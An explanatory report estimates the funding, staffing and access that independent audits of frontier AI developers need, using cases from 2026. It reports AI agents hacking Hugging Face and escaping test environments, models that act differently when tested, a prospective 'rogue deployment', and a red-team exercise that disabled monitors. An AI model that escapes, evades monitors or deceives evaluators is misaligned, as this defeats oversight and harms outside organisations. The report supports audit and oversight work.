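# The funding and capacity that independent technical audits of frontier AI developers require

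## What a technical audit of an AI developer is and what it needs

A technical audit of an AI developer is an outside check of the company's safety and security claims, systems and practices, in which the auditor sees information that the public does not. This report covers audits of frontier AI developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google whose general-purpose AI systems are the best in the world or within about a year of the best. Financial auditors and aircraft certifiers have done comparable work for decades, but the practice is new in AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found a growing field of outside testing but no auditing in this full sense.

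A handful of organisations do most of that testing. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do and investigates incidents in which they misbehave. Apollo Research specialises in detecting deception by AI systems. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, focuses on examining the inner workings of models, and SecureBio, also a non-profit, tests models for biological capabilities that someone might misuse. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the US federal government, and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests them for the UK government. AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is a think tank that works on auditing standards. Its founder, Miles Brundage, told Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, that it does not offer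 audits, but it does plan some pilot projects, according to Brundage in *The Launch of AVERI*.

Demand for outside evaluators rose sharply in 2026 after two events, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, hacked into the model-hosting company Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators, and executives of six large technology companies signed a voluntary White House document with a similar pledge, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

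### Evaluation, verification and audit

An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. An evaluator might ask a model several hundred questions about virology, or give it an unsupervised task on which it could cheat. Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's statement of how much computing power a training run used. An audit combines the two in a systematic examination of a company's records, technology and conduct, giving outsiders grounds for believing or disbelieving what the company has told them.

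A developer might state that its model refuses to help with weapons and that it releases no model until the safety team has approved it. An evaluator can test the refusals from outside the company, but has to examine records and interview staff to check the approval rule, because the model's answers don't show whether the safety team approved its release.

In an intermediate kind of audit, outside assessors review a developer's tests without repeating them. Before releasing its gpt-oss model, OpenAI trained a version to behave as dangerously as possible to learn how bad the worst case could be. Repeating that work would have taken a lot of resources, so the company invited outside assessors to spend several weeks reviewing its methods and results. The assessors checked the reasoning but took no independent measurements, and OpenAI changed the procedure after their comments.

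One argument for using outside auditors is that much of the evidence that a system is safe consists of details a developer has good reason not to publish. Apollo Research points out that a third party can read the sensitive material and report only the conclusion, and can also pool expertise across several developers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says such assessments complement but cannot replace a developer's internal safety work, because internal teams know their systems best.

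### Why an audit covers the whole company

An auditor can assess a model correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company that built it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe several ways it can happen. A developer runs many systems, including research models that only its own staff use and versions with different safeguards for particular customers, so the flagship product may pass an audit even though another system is riskier. Adding a tool or relaxing a filter can change what a model does in practice, even if the model itself stays the same. Components that are safe alone may also be unsafe together. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in one chat may still contribute to the harm when software splits the work into steps that look innocent.

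The mismatch is greatest in security, where a company may protect its public product well but leave its internal repositories exposed. A thief who copies a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, can run the model without the product's safeguards. At least two frontier developers have lost research secrets to theft, according to Brundage and colleagues.

They therefore want a lead auditor to examine three things together: the models and the systems around them, the computing hardware and how the company uses it, and governance. Hardware matters because even an unannounced large training run uses computing time, and a company that cannot account for its computing time either does not understand its own activities or is hiding some of them. Governance covers who may approve a release, how the company handles incidents, and whether staff cut corners under pressure. When the paper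 appeared in January 2026, however, outside assessors mostly tested models, and its authors knew of no explicit third-party assessment of any frontier developer's safety culture.

A company-wide view also affects when to test. Results become outdated when systems change, and UK AISI has suggested testing when a model exceeds the previous state of the art, after major updates or new features, and when outside research makes it possible to get more capability out of an existing model.

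### Black-box, gray-box and white-box access

With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to a system and study the outputs, but cannot see how the system produces them. Most outside evaluators get only this. CAISI had close to this level of access when it tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), early access helped the CAISI team understand the product's architecture, and the team later attacked the released version. It found two previously unknown vulnerabilities and combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent. The attack worked about half the time and could have let an outsider control the computer systems the agent was using in that session.

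Gray-box access adds some of the model's internals, such as its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) or the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs. UK AISI had this kind of access when it tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. According to *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*, TMCnet's summary of the same OpenAI post, the institute received non-public model variants with some protections lifted, internal policy documents, and the chain of thought of the models that monitor for misuse. It filed more than a dozen vulnerability reports.

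White-box access lets an auditor examine the whole model, including its weights and its internal activity as it runs. The nearest current example is the work of Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that, under a November 2026 agreement, Goodfire's researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models during training. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so this is closer to contract work than to an audit, but a white-box audit would need the same depth of access. Access to training data, source code and company records has to be granted separately, and without it an auditor could hold a model's weights and still know nothing about how the company decided to release it.

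Depth of access has become more important as models have improved. Apollo Research (2026) describes models that can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. A deceptive model with that ability could look harmless in a black-box evaluation, so the firm concludes that outside evaluators need white-box access for their evidence to remain useful.

### The four assurance levels

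Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale of AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to express how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. Brundage and colleagues estimated the readiness dates in January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system, plus its chain of thought; a few internal documents and interviews | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documentation | Capabilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Achievable now |
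| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box access to key systems; samples of logs; safety documents; interviews across departments | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with continuous monitoring | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
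| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access, tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Wholly new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This finding is useful, but it covers one system over a short period and depends on the company having been candid. At AAL-2, the auditor reruns a sample of the company's own tests and checks that the model being tested is the one customers use. An AAL-3 auditor could state that the company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size, but would need an account of where all the company's computing power went to support that claim.

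The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. It counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits. It describes AAL-3 as at least very difficult today and AAL-4 as infeasible, and its dates for both assume that significant investment starts soon. These levels are hard to reach because auditors need evidence complete enough to rule out, for example, that someone switched off a safety feature for a moment or carried a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. An AAL-1 engagement costs a few hundred thousand dollars, and the cost rises to several million a year at the top level.

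OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 show how far practice has moved since then. Apollo Research is placing six people inside the company for four months, with access to selected unreleased models, training data and monitoring records. METR will examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own tests of whether its models behave as intended, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This resembles AAL-2 in duration and depth but not in breadth, since the assessments concern the alignment and monitoring of particular models and leave out most of the company's security and decision-making. Anthropic has promised the consulting firm Accenture access comparable to an employee's as its first embedded evaluator, meaning an outside auditor who works inside the developer with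 such access. Tom's Guide reported that Anthropic acknowledges there are no settled standards for this access yet.

### The four inputs: people, compute, tests and cooperation

An audit at any level consumes qualified people, compute, and tests and tools, and it depends on the developer's cooperation.

An audit team must understand AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, and for some questions a specialist field such as biosecurity. Few people have expertise in all of these areas. Brundage described to Kahn mixed teams with members from an audit firm, a cybersecurity firm, an AI safety non-profit and a university.

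Auditors use compute, the computing power needed to train, run or test AI systems, to run tests, often many at once, and to repeat them when a result looks odd or the model changes. Their tests and tools include private question sets that the developer has never seen and so cannot train on, the software that runs them, and programs for searching large volumes of logs. These tests and tools need constant renewal. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. An agent that works for hours with many tools needs a different sort of test. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that each step from a model to a system to several interacting agents adds more sources of variation in the results.

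An auditor with enough money and time can hire staff, rent computers and pay engineers to build tests. But a closed, unreleased model runs only where its developer allows, so even a well-funded auditor needs the developer's permission to run it on rented computers.

Cooperation covers that permission, along with time, documents, candid staff and the freedom to publish, all of which the developer controls. Companies "have all the bargaining power", the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told NPR. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test its Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four. According to a standard that several evaluators have adopted, at least 20 are often necessary. A bigger budget would not have given SecureBio more time.

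The November agreements have the same imbalance. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research on grounds of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, and chooses which employees the team may speak to; Transluce sees only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Apollo may publish what it learns in conversation with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how the refusal weakens its conclusions, which gives it some leverage. Employees may not be candid either. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed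 for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

Developers have legitimate reasons for caution, because a rival or a foreign government might steal a model's weights or training methods from an auditor who holds them. Money can help a little by paying for secure rooms, monitored laptops and software that lets an auditor test a model without full access to it. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried such software, but so far only on small models that are not in commercial use. These precautions make it less risky for a developer to agree to an audit, but they do not oblige it to agree. Kokotajlo proposes a law that would require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

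## What a single audit costs

The largest item in the cost of an audit is usually the time of the people who carry it out. Compute, security and tools add to the bill, and so do the hours that the developer's own employees spend finding documents and answering questions. As a formula:

Cost of an audit = (staff-years × full cost per staff-year) + compute + security and tools + the developer's staff time

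A staff-year is one person's work for one year, so four people working for three months make one staff-year. Its full cost includes salary, overheads such as rent and software, and a share of the cost of the managers and administrators who support the work. The overheads include an auditor's everyday security and tools, so the separate item covers only what a particular audit needs beyond them, such as a locked room or a new set of tests.

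### The cost of a staff-year

METR's 2024 tax filing allows a rough estimate of the cost of a staff-year. According to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, METR spent $8,234,524 that year, including $4,080,637 on pay. These figures don't include a headcount, so the estimate has to start from the pay of the 11 employees the filing names.

Own calculation from METR's filing:

- Total spending for each dollar of pay: $8,234,524 ÷ $4,080,637 = $2.02
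- Average pay of the 11 named employees, counting other compensation and pay from related organisations: $2,586,810 ÷ 11 = about $235,000
- Full cost per staff-year: $235,000 × 2.02 = about $475,000

The average is probably too high for METR as a whole, because such filings name officers and the best-paid employees. But the figures are two years old and leave out the compute that METR gets free from developers.

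AVERI's budget offers a check. Kahn reported that the institute was seeking $13 million to cover 14 staff and two years of operations.

Own calculation from AVERI's budget: $13,000,000 ÷ 14 people ÷ 2 years = about $464,000 per staff-year

The evidence is weaker than the close agreement between the two results suggests. AVERI's number is a fundraising target, and a think tank does not have the same expenses as an organisation that tests models. Still, $470,000 per staff-year is a reasonable working figure, and the calculations below use it. If METR's average pay was $175,000, a staff-year would cost about $350,000, and the staff costs below would fall by a quarter.

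### Price estimates for the four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues priced each of their assurance levels in January 2026. They call the figures loose estimates, made "with very high uncertainty", and don't break them down into staff, compute and other items. Dividing each price by $470,000 gives the most labour it could buy if the auditor spent all of it on labour.

| Level | Estimated price | Staff-years the price would buy (own calculation) |
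|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | $300,000 to $600,000 per engagement | 0.6 to 1.3 |
| AAL-2 | About $1 million or more per engagement | 2.1 or more |
| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | Several million dollars a year | 6.4 a year for every $3 million |

At AAL-1, the money would pay a team of four for about two to four months, which fits the "few weeks to a few months" the level allows. Audits cost more as more organisations are involved. One evaluation organisation or a small team can do an AAL-1 audit. An AAL-2 audit has a lead auditor, who may hire subcontractors for specialised fields such as security and biosafety. AAL-3 requires several accredited auditors working for years. At AAL-4, several independently chosen teams check the same company and take apart samples of its hardware to look for tampering.

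Brundage and colleagues think automation could lower these costs, and so could spreading the initial cost of infrastructure over many audits. They add that auditors may want to spend more on compute as the consequences of missing a problem grow, which could cancel the savings.

Few engagements were available for comparison when these estimates were published. Two much larger ones began in autumn 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI each gave an outside team of six people access to internal systems.

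### Apollo Research at OpenAI

Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI states the size of the team and the length of its stay, so the staff cost is easy to work out.

Own calculation:

- 6 people × 4 months ÷ 12 = 2 staff-years
- 2 staff-years × $470,000 = $940,000

This assumes that all six work on the project full-time. The result is close to the estimate of about $1 million for an AAL-2 audit.

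For that effort, Apollo will assess four claims about subversion, meaning a model covertly working against its developer's intentions. The claims, which Mowshowitz quotes from the announcement, are that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during use inside OpenAI, and that the company could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the rest. On these figures, checking one claim costs about $235,000 in staff time.

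Access covers only agreed claims, particular models and set periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. This is narrower than an AAL-2 audit, so OpenAI is getting part of one for roughly the estimated price of the whole, which suggests that $1 million is a minimum.

OpenAI has agreements with METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will study the company's largest reinforcement learning run and has reached a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring of its own models. For the study of the training run, METR can query intermediate versions of the model and read records of the model's attempts at tasks, and it sets its own priorities within the agreed limits. Transluce will concentrate on OpenAI's tests of model behaviour after the final stages of training, ITPro reports. Goodfire's researchers will use their own software and publish some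 of what they learn.

If each of the other three agreements also took two staff-years, which is a guess, the staff cost of all four would be 4 × $940,000, or about $3.8 million (own calculation). Most of the company's security and decision-making would still be unexamined.

Restrictions on access can also make each staff-year less productive. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seem to be free to talk to employees. An assessor who cannot read the messages has to reconstruct the discussions from interviews and documents, or do without them. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors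 may ask to speak to employees not yet on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic has gone further with METR. On 15 October 2026 it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly similar to what its own risk assessment teams have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues. The team does not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

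NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing for outside evaluators. In the lowest tier, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is now in this tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators may dispute in public. The top tier has similar publication rights and adds access close to an employee's. Anthropic had promised such access to Accenture in September, but in mid-October only METR had it. Anthropic's work with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, was still at an early stage.

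The tiers define what an evaluator may see and say. They set no minimum for staff or hours, so the cost depends on how large a team the evaluator can spare. For METR's current team it would be:

Own calculation:

- 6 people × $470,000 = $2.82 million for a full year
- $2.82 million ÷ 12 = $235,000 a month

That is already close to the "several million dollars" a year that Brundage and colleagues expect AAL-3 to cost, even though the engagement falls well short of AAL-3. METR lacks full white-box access because it cannot see some details of model architecture, and it has no second team of auditors working alongside it.

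Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. He says that auditors with employee-level access have as much to read as an employee, including incident reports, test results and records of training runs. A team that also has to design its own tests will spend most of its time keeping up, he says, and some things will go unreviewed. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks. Krell answers that large banks get teams of examiners, who rotate and follow procedures developed over decades.

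His objection is about coverage, and more staff would partly answer it. If Anthropic admitted two more teams of the same size, one for security and one for compute and governance, the annual staff cost would be about $8.5 million (18 × $470,000, own calculation). The number of teams is an assumption, but a modest one for a company-wide audit. "Several million dollars" a year therefore looks low for AAL-3, and lower still for AAL-4, where several teams would each have to check the company independently.

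### What the work produces

Some useful work is inexpensive. METR's *Updates* page lists two exercises from 2026 in which outsiders attacked the systems developers use to monitor their own AI agents. In the first, one METR employee spent three weeks on Anthropic's monitoring. In the second, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks on OpenAI's.

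Own calculation:

- Anthropic exercise: 1 person × 3 weeks ÷ 52 × $470,000 = about $27,000
- OpenAI exercise: 2 people × 3 weeks ÷ 52 × $470,000 = about $54,000

Preparation and writing would add to both figures. Each exercise uncovered new vulnerabilities. At Anthropic, the researcher played a misbehaving AI model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR cautioned that monitors able to read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attack almost at once, and that a model of that time would have had to plan in writing. The exercise was cheap because it addressed one question about one set of systems, even though the researcher had deep access.

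Reviewing a developer's own reports is another fairly small job. In May 2026, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument about the risk that AI would speed up AI research and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR objected to the survey's sample size, wording and coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. A reviewer can find such faults largely by reading, with few tests.

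METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was much more ambitious. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model, including its unedited chain of thought, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company and then, in May, published one covering all four. The public report drew on six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges (one was to hack METR's infrastructure), records of past incidents and information about the companies' monitoring.

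METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the ability, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it robust. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected that to change within months as the models improved.

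METR has not given a cost for this work. Suppose 12 people, a number chosen only for illustration, worked on it full-time for the three months from February to May.

Own calculation:

- 12 people × 3 months ÷ 12 = 3 staff-years
- 3 staff-years × $470,000 = $1.41 million
- $1.41 million ÷ 4 companies = about $350,000 per company

On that assumption, each company's share falls within the AAL-1 range, partly because METR could use the same benchmarks and methods for all four. The companies' control over the process limited what the money bought. Each could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its information, and METR let them redact or anonymise what they had shared. METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships affected which redactions it resisted. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing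 on its main conclusion.

Longer access to one company allows a more specific finding. In November METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Chan and Huamani write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that the study used staff interviews and internal data that Anthropic supplied over about 11 weeks. A team of six working full-time for those 11 weeks would have cost about $600,000 (own calculation: 6 × 11 ÷ 52 × $470,000; METR's actual staffing may have differed). Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions, including an analysis of what might slow the acceleration.

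METR's review of 20 October shows how much uncertainty can remain even after a serious examination. METR examined the part of Anthropic's August risk report on misalignment, the danger that models pursue aims their developer did not intend. In that report, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR's best guess was that "low" was right, but it based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training.

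METR could not rule out that the models were misaligned. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* called Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate" for doing so with confidence. METR was also not confident that its own methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. It saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed.

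Staying informed costs more because audits go out of date quickly. Anthropic's report covered the period up to 15 July, and the review of it appeared 14 weeks after that date. By then METR had published a separate evaluation of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. A company that changes this quickly needs repeated audits, and the price has to include them.

### Compute, security and the developer's share

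Developers bear a good part of an audit's cost, and that part does not appear in the auditor's accounts. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but developers have given it model access and free tokens, the units in which they meter model use. OpenAI is also giving Apollo the tools and compute for its tests.

Token use by OpenAI's own researchers is a rough guide to what that compute is worth. ITPro reports that they use about $600 of tokens a day on average, and that some use more than $7,000. Four months contain about 87 working days.

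Own calculation for a team of six:

- At the average rate: 6 people × 87 days × $600 = about $313,000
- At the highest rate: 6 people × 87 days × $7,000 = about $3.65 million

At the average rate, compute costs a third as much as Apollo's staff, and at the highest rate it costs almost four times as much. These figures are probably based on roughly what customers pay, so running the models would cost OpenAI less. Heavy compute use is plausible in an audit, since the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of compute.

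Both the developer and the auditor pay for security. Anthropic supplies METR's team with laptops and offices, which keeps sensitive material on equipment that Anthropic controls. The auditor still has to protect the information it holds itself. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted within the organisation, and limits who may see or discuss each level (METR, 2026). Despite these precautions, attackers stole a key for using public models from a METR researcher's personal cloud computer in 2026, and METR noticed only when usage jumped. It cancelled the researcher's access, replaced credentials, wiped a laptop and notified the developer concerned, and an outside security firm, Calif, then checked its findings (METR, 2026). METR found no sign that the attackers had taken anything beyond the key, but the response still required staff time and consultants'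 fees. The theft of a model or training method would cost far more, and the developer would bear most of the loss.

The developer's staff time is the hardest item to price. For a review in October 2025, Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. Staff had to find the documents, decide what METR could see, draft the answers and check the result for trade secrets. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR thanked staff at all four companies for their substantial effort in a process that had no template. Under OpenAI's agreement with Apollo, OpenAI's employees also have to prepare and approve any formal attestation that Apollo needs before it can publish.

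No developer has published how many hours its staff spend supporting an audit. If supporting Apollo takes the equivalent of two full-time OpenAI employees, the whole engagement might cost as follows.

| Item | Own calculation | Amount | Provided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's staff | 6 people × 4/12 year × $470,000 | $940,000 | Apollo |
| Compute | 6 people × 87 days × $600 | $313,000 | OpenAI |
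| OpenAI's staff time | 2 people × 4/12 year × $470,000 | $313,000 | OpenAI |
| Extra security and tools | No reliable figure | Not included | Mostly OpenAI |
| Total | | About $1.57 million | |

Apollo's staff account for about 60% of the total. The estimate of OpenAI's share is probably low, because the company pays its researchers more than a non-profit can, and the people who know most about one training run are the ones it least wants to take off the next. A developer that gives auditors only its spare staff saves money, but the auditors wait longer for answers or get them from people who know less.

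## Staff: how many qualified auditors there are and what more money would add

Perhaps 55 to 100 people outside government do technical work on the safety of frontier developers' systems as external evaluators. This is an estimate because auditors publish little about how their staff divide their time.

### The current headcount

METR had about 30 people in April 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, and fewer than 50 full-time staff in October, according to CNBC. In late November, METR listed 25 technical and seven operations staff, in addition to its leadership and policy staff. Not all of the technical staff work on audits. Eleven people, including chief executive Beth Barnes, contributed to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), a study of publicly available models.

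In a job advertisement from about June 2026, Apollo Research described itself as a team of about 35 in London and elsewhere in Europe, with a new office opening in San Francisco. Some of the team work on Watcher, a commercial product that monitors coding agents for other organisations. Apollo Research has been recruiting engineers and a manager for Watcher, so part of the firm's growth will not add auditors.

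Vals AI, a for-profit start-up, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026. It builds benchmarks (standard sets of scored tasks) that measure how well models do the work of particular industries. The results help a bank or law firm choose a model, but provide little evidence about whether a developer has its models under control. No reliable headcount is available for Transluce or SecureBio.

| Organisation | Total staff | Technical work on frontier developers' safety (own estimate) |
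|---|---|---|
| METR | More than 32, fewer than 50 | 25 to 30 |
| Apollo Research | About 35, plus San Francisco | 15 to 20 |
| Vals AI | About 30 | 0 to 10 |
| Transluce and SecureBio together | No reliable figure | 15 to 40 (assumed) |
| Total | | 55 to 100 |

The assumption about Transluce and SecureBio accounts for more than half the gap between the low and high totals. The table leaves out companies such as Goodfire and Faculty, which have only recently begun working inside developers. It also leaves out Redwood Research, whose staff join some of METR's projects.

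The two six-person teams now inside Anthropic and OpenAI take up a noticeable share of this workforce.

Own calculation from METR's staff list:

- METR's team at Anthropic: 6 ÷ 25 = 24% of its listed technical staff
- A team of that size at each of the four companies in the Frontier Risk Report: 4 × 6 = 24 people, leaving one for everything else

Most investigations have had fewer people. Two METR employees and a contractor investigated the attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents eventually took part. Four METR researchers carried out the 11-week study of how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). With four people instead of the six assumed earlier, the study's estimated staff cost falls from about $600,000 to about $400,000 (own calculation: 4 × 11 ÷ 52 × $470,000).

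### The skills one audit needs

Brundage and colleagues want an audit to address four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, poor information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. A company-wide audit with that scope needs at least five skills, and different organisations hold them.

| Skill | Use in an audit | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning engineering | Running and retraining models, repeating a developer's tests, searching training records | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce |
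| Alignment research | Judging whether a model has aims its developer did not intend, and whether it hides them | METR, Apollo Research |
| Cybersecurity | Checking whether a thief could copy the weights or a model could disable its monitors | Specialist security firms, CAISI |
| Biosecurity | Judging whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon | SecureBio |
| Audit method | Sampling records, interviewing staff, keeping evidence, wording conclusions carefully | Large professional firms such as Accenture |

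Testing a single model requires several of them, and a company-wide audit requires all five. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside assessments of long autonomous tasks, deception, the planning of laboratory work and offensive cybersecurity.

Small auditors have specialised instead. METR focuses on the risk that developers lose control of their AI agents, and Apollo Research focuses on deception. In *Careers at Apollo*, Apollo Research asks applicants for technical posts to have experience of building AI agents and retraining language models. It asks applicants for research posts to also have direct experience of subjects such as deception. Someone with that background may never have learned how to judge a virology protocol or test a data centre's locks.

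A team of six could include one specialist in each of the five skills and one other person. But nobody on it could properly check the virologist's work, and if the security specialist left, the security part of the audit would stop. A team of ten, with two people for each skill, would cost $4.7 million a year in staff (own calculation: 10 × $470,000).

Auditors need skills as well as access. When METR's team moved into Anthropic, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

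### Why METR struggles to hire

In the summer of 2026 Barnes told Business Insider that METR had raised substantial funding but was struggling to find enough talented researchers to hire. METR had around 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000, according to Business Standard. In August it announced commitments of about $71 million.

Own calculation:

- $71,000,000 ÷ $470,000 = about 151 staff-years
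- 151 staff-years ÷ 50 people = about 3 years

METR could therefore employ 50 people for three years without raising any more, if it spent the whole sum on staff and their overheads.

METR was more positive about hiring in its June report to donors. It described strong interest from candidates and said it had hired researchers from top PhD programmes, made some of its best infrastructure contractors permanent and recruited an experienced chief operating officer. Both accounts may be true, since good graduates may be easier to find than people who can lead an investigation inside a developer as soon as they are hired, and demand for such people rose sharply after June.

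Selection also takes time. According to METR's *Careers*, applicants may face a coding test, take-home work, several interviews and a trial of about two days in the office. Apollo Research sets a task of two hours or more, typically followed by three specialist interviews and a final one with its leadership. It aims for successful candidates to start within three months of applying. In a small organisation, auditors often have to set and mark the tests and conduct the interviews. Apollo offers no internships, so newcomers have to learn much of the work elsewhere, though its staff mentor people on outside fellowship programmes.

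METR's headcounts give a rough idea of how fast it can grow.

Own calculation:

- April to early August 2026: 35 − 30 = 5 more people in about 4 months, or 15 a year
- Technical share, from the staff list: 25 ÷ (25 + 7) = 78%, or about 12 technical staff a year
- Time to double the technical staff from 25 to 50: 25 ÷ 12 = about 2 years

The headcounts are approximate and predate the new money, so METR may now be growing faster. Vals AI almost quadrupled its staff within a year, but it hires for different work.

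AI systems cannot yet replace the scarcest staff. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its employees found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving much faster at work that a computer can check automatically, so an auditor can give them much of the coding and have its staff decide what to test. That saves time, but more capable models need harder tests, which people still have to design.

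### Pay and the movement of staff

METR says its base salaries are competitive with those at the top AI companies. Its highest advertised salary is more than twice the $235,000 average for the 11 employees in its 2024 tax filing. Academics earn far less. Celia Ford reports in Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (2026) that median salaries for US professors of philosophy, political science and economics range from $80,000 to $124,000, and that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much.

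| Post | Annual pay |
|---|---|
| US professor of philosophy, political science or economics (median) | $80,000 to $124,000 |
| METR, average of 11 named employees, 2024 | About $235,000 |
| Anthropic, entry-level research economist (own calculation: 3 × the professors' range) | Just under $240,000 to $372,000 |
| METR, highest advertised salary, 2026 | $503,000 |

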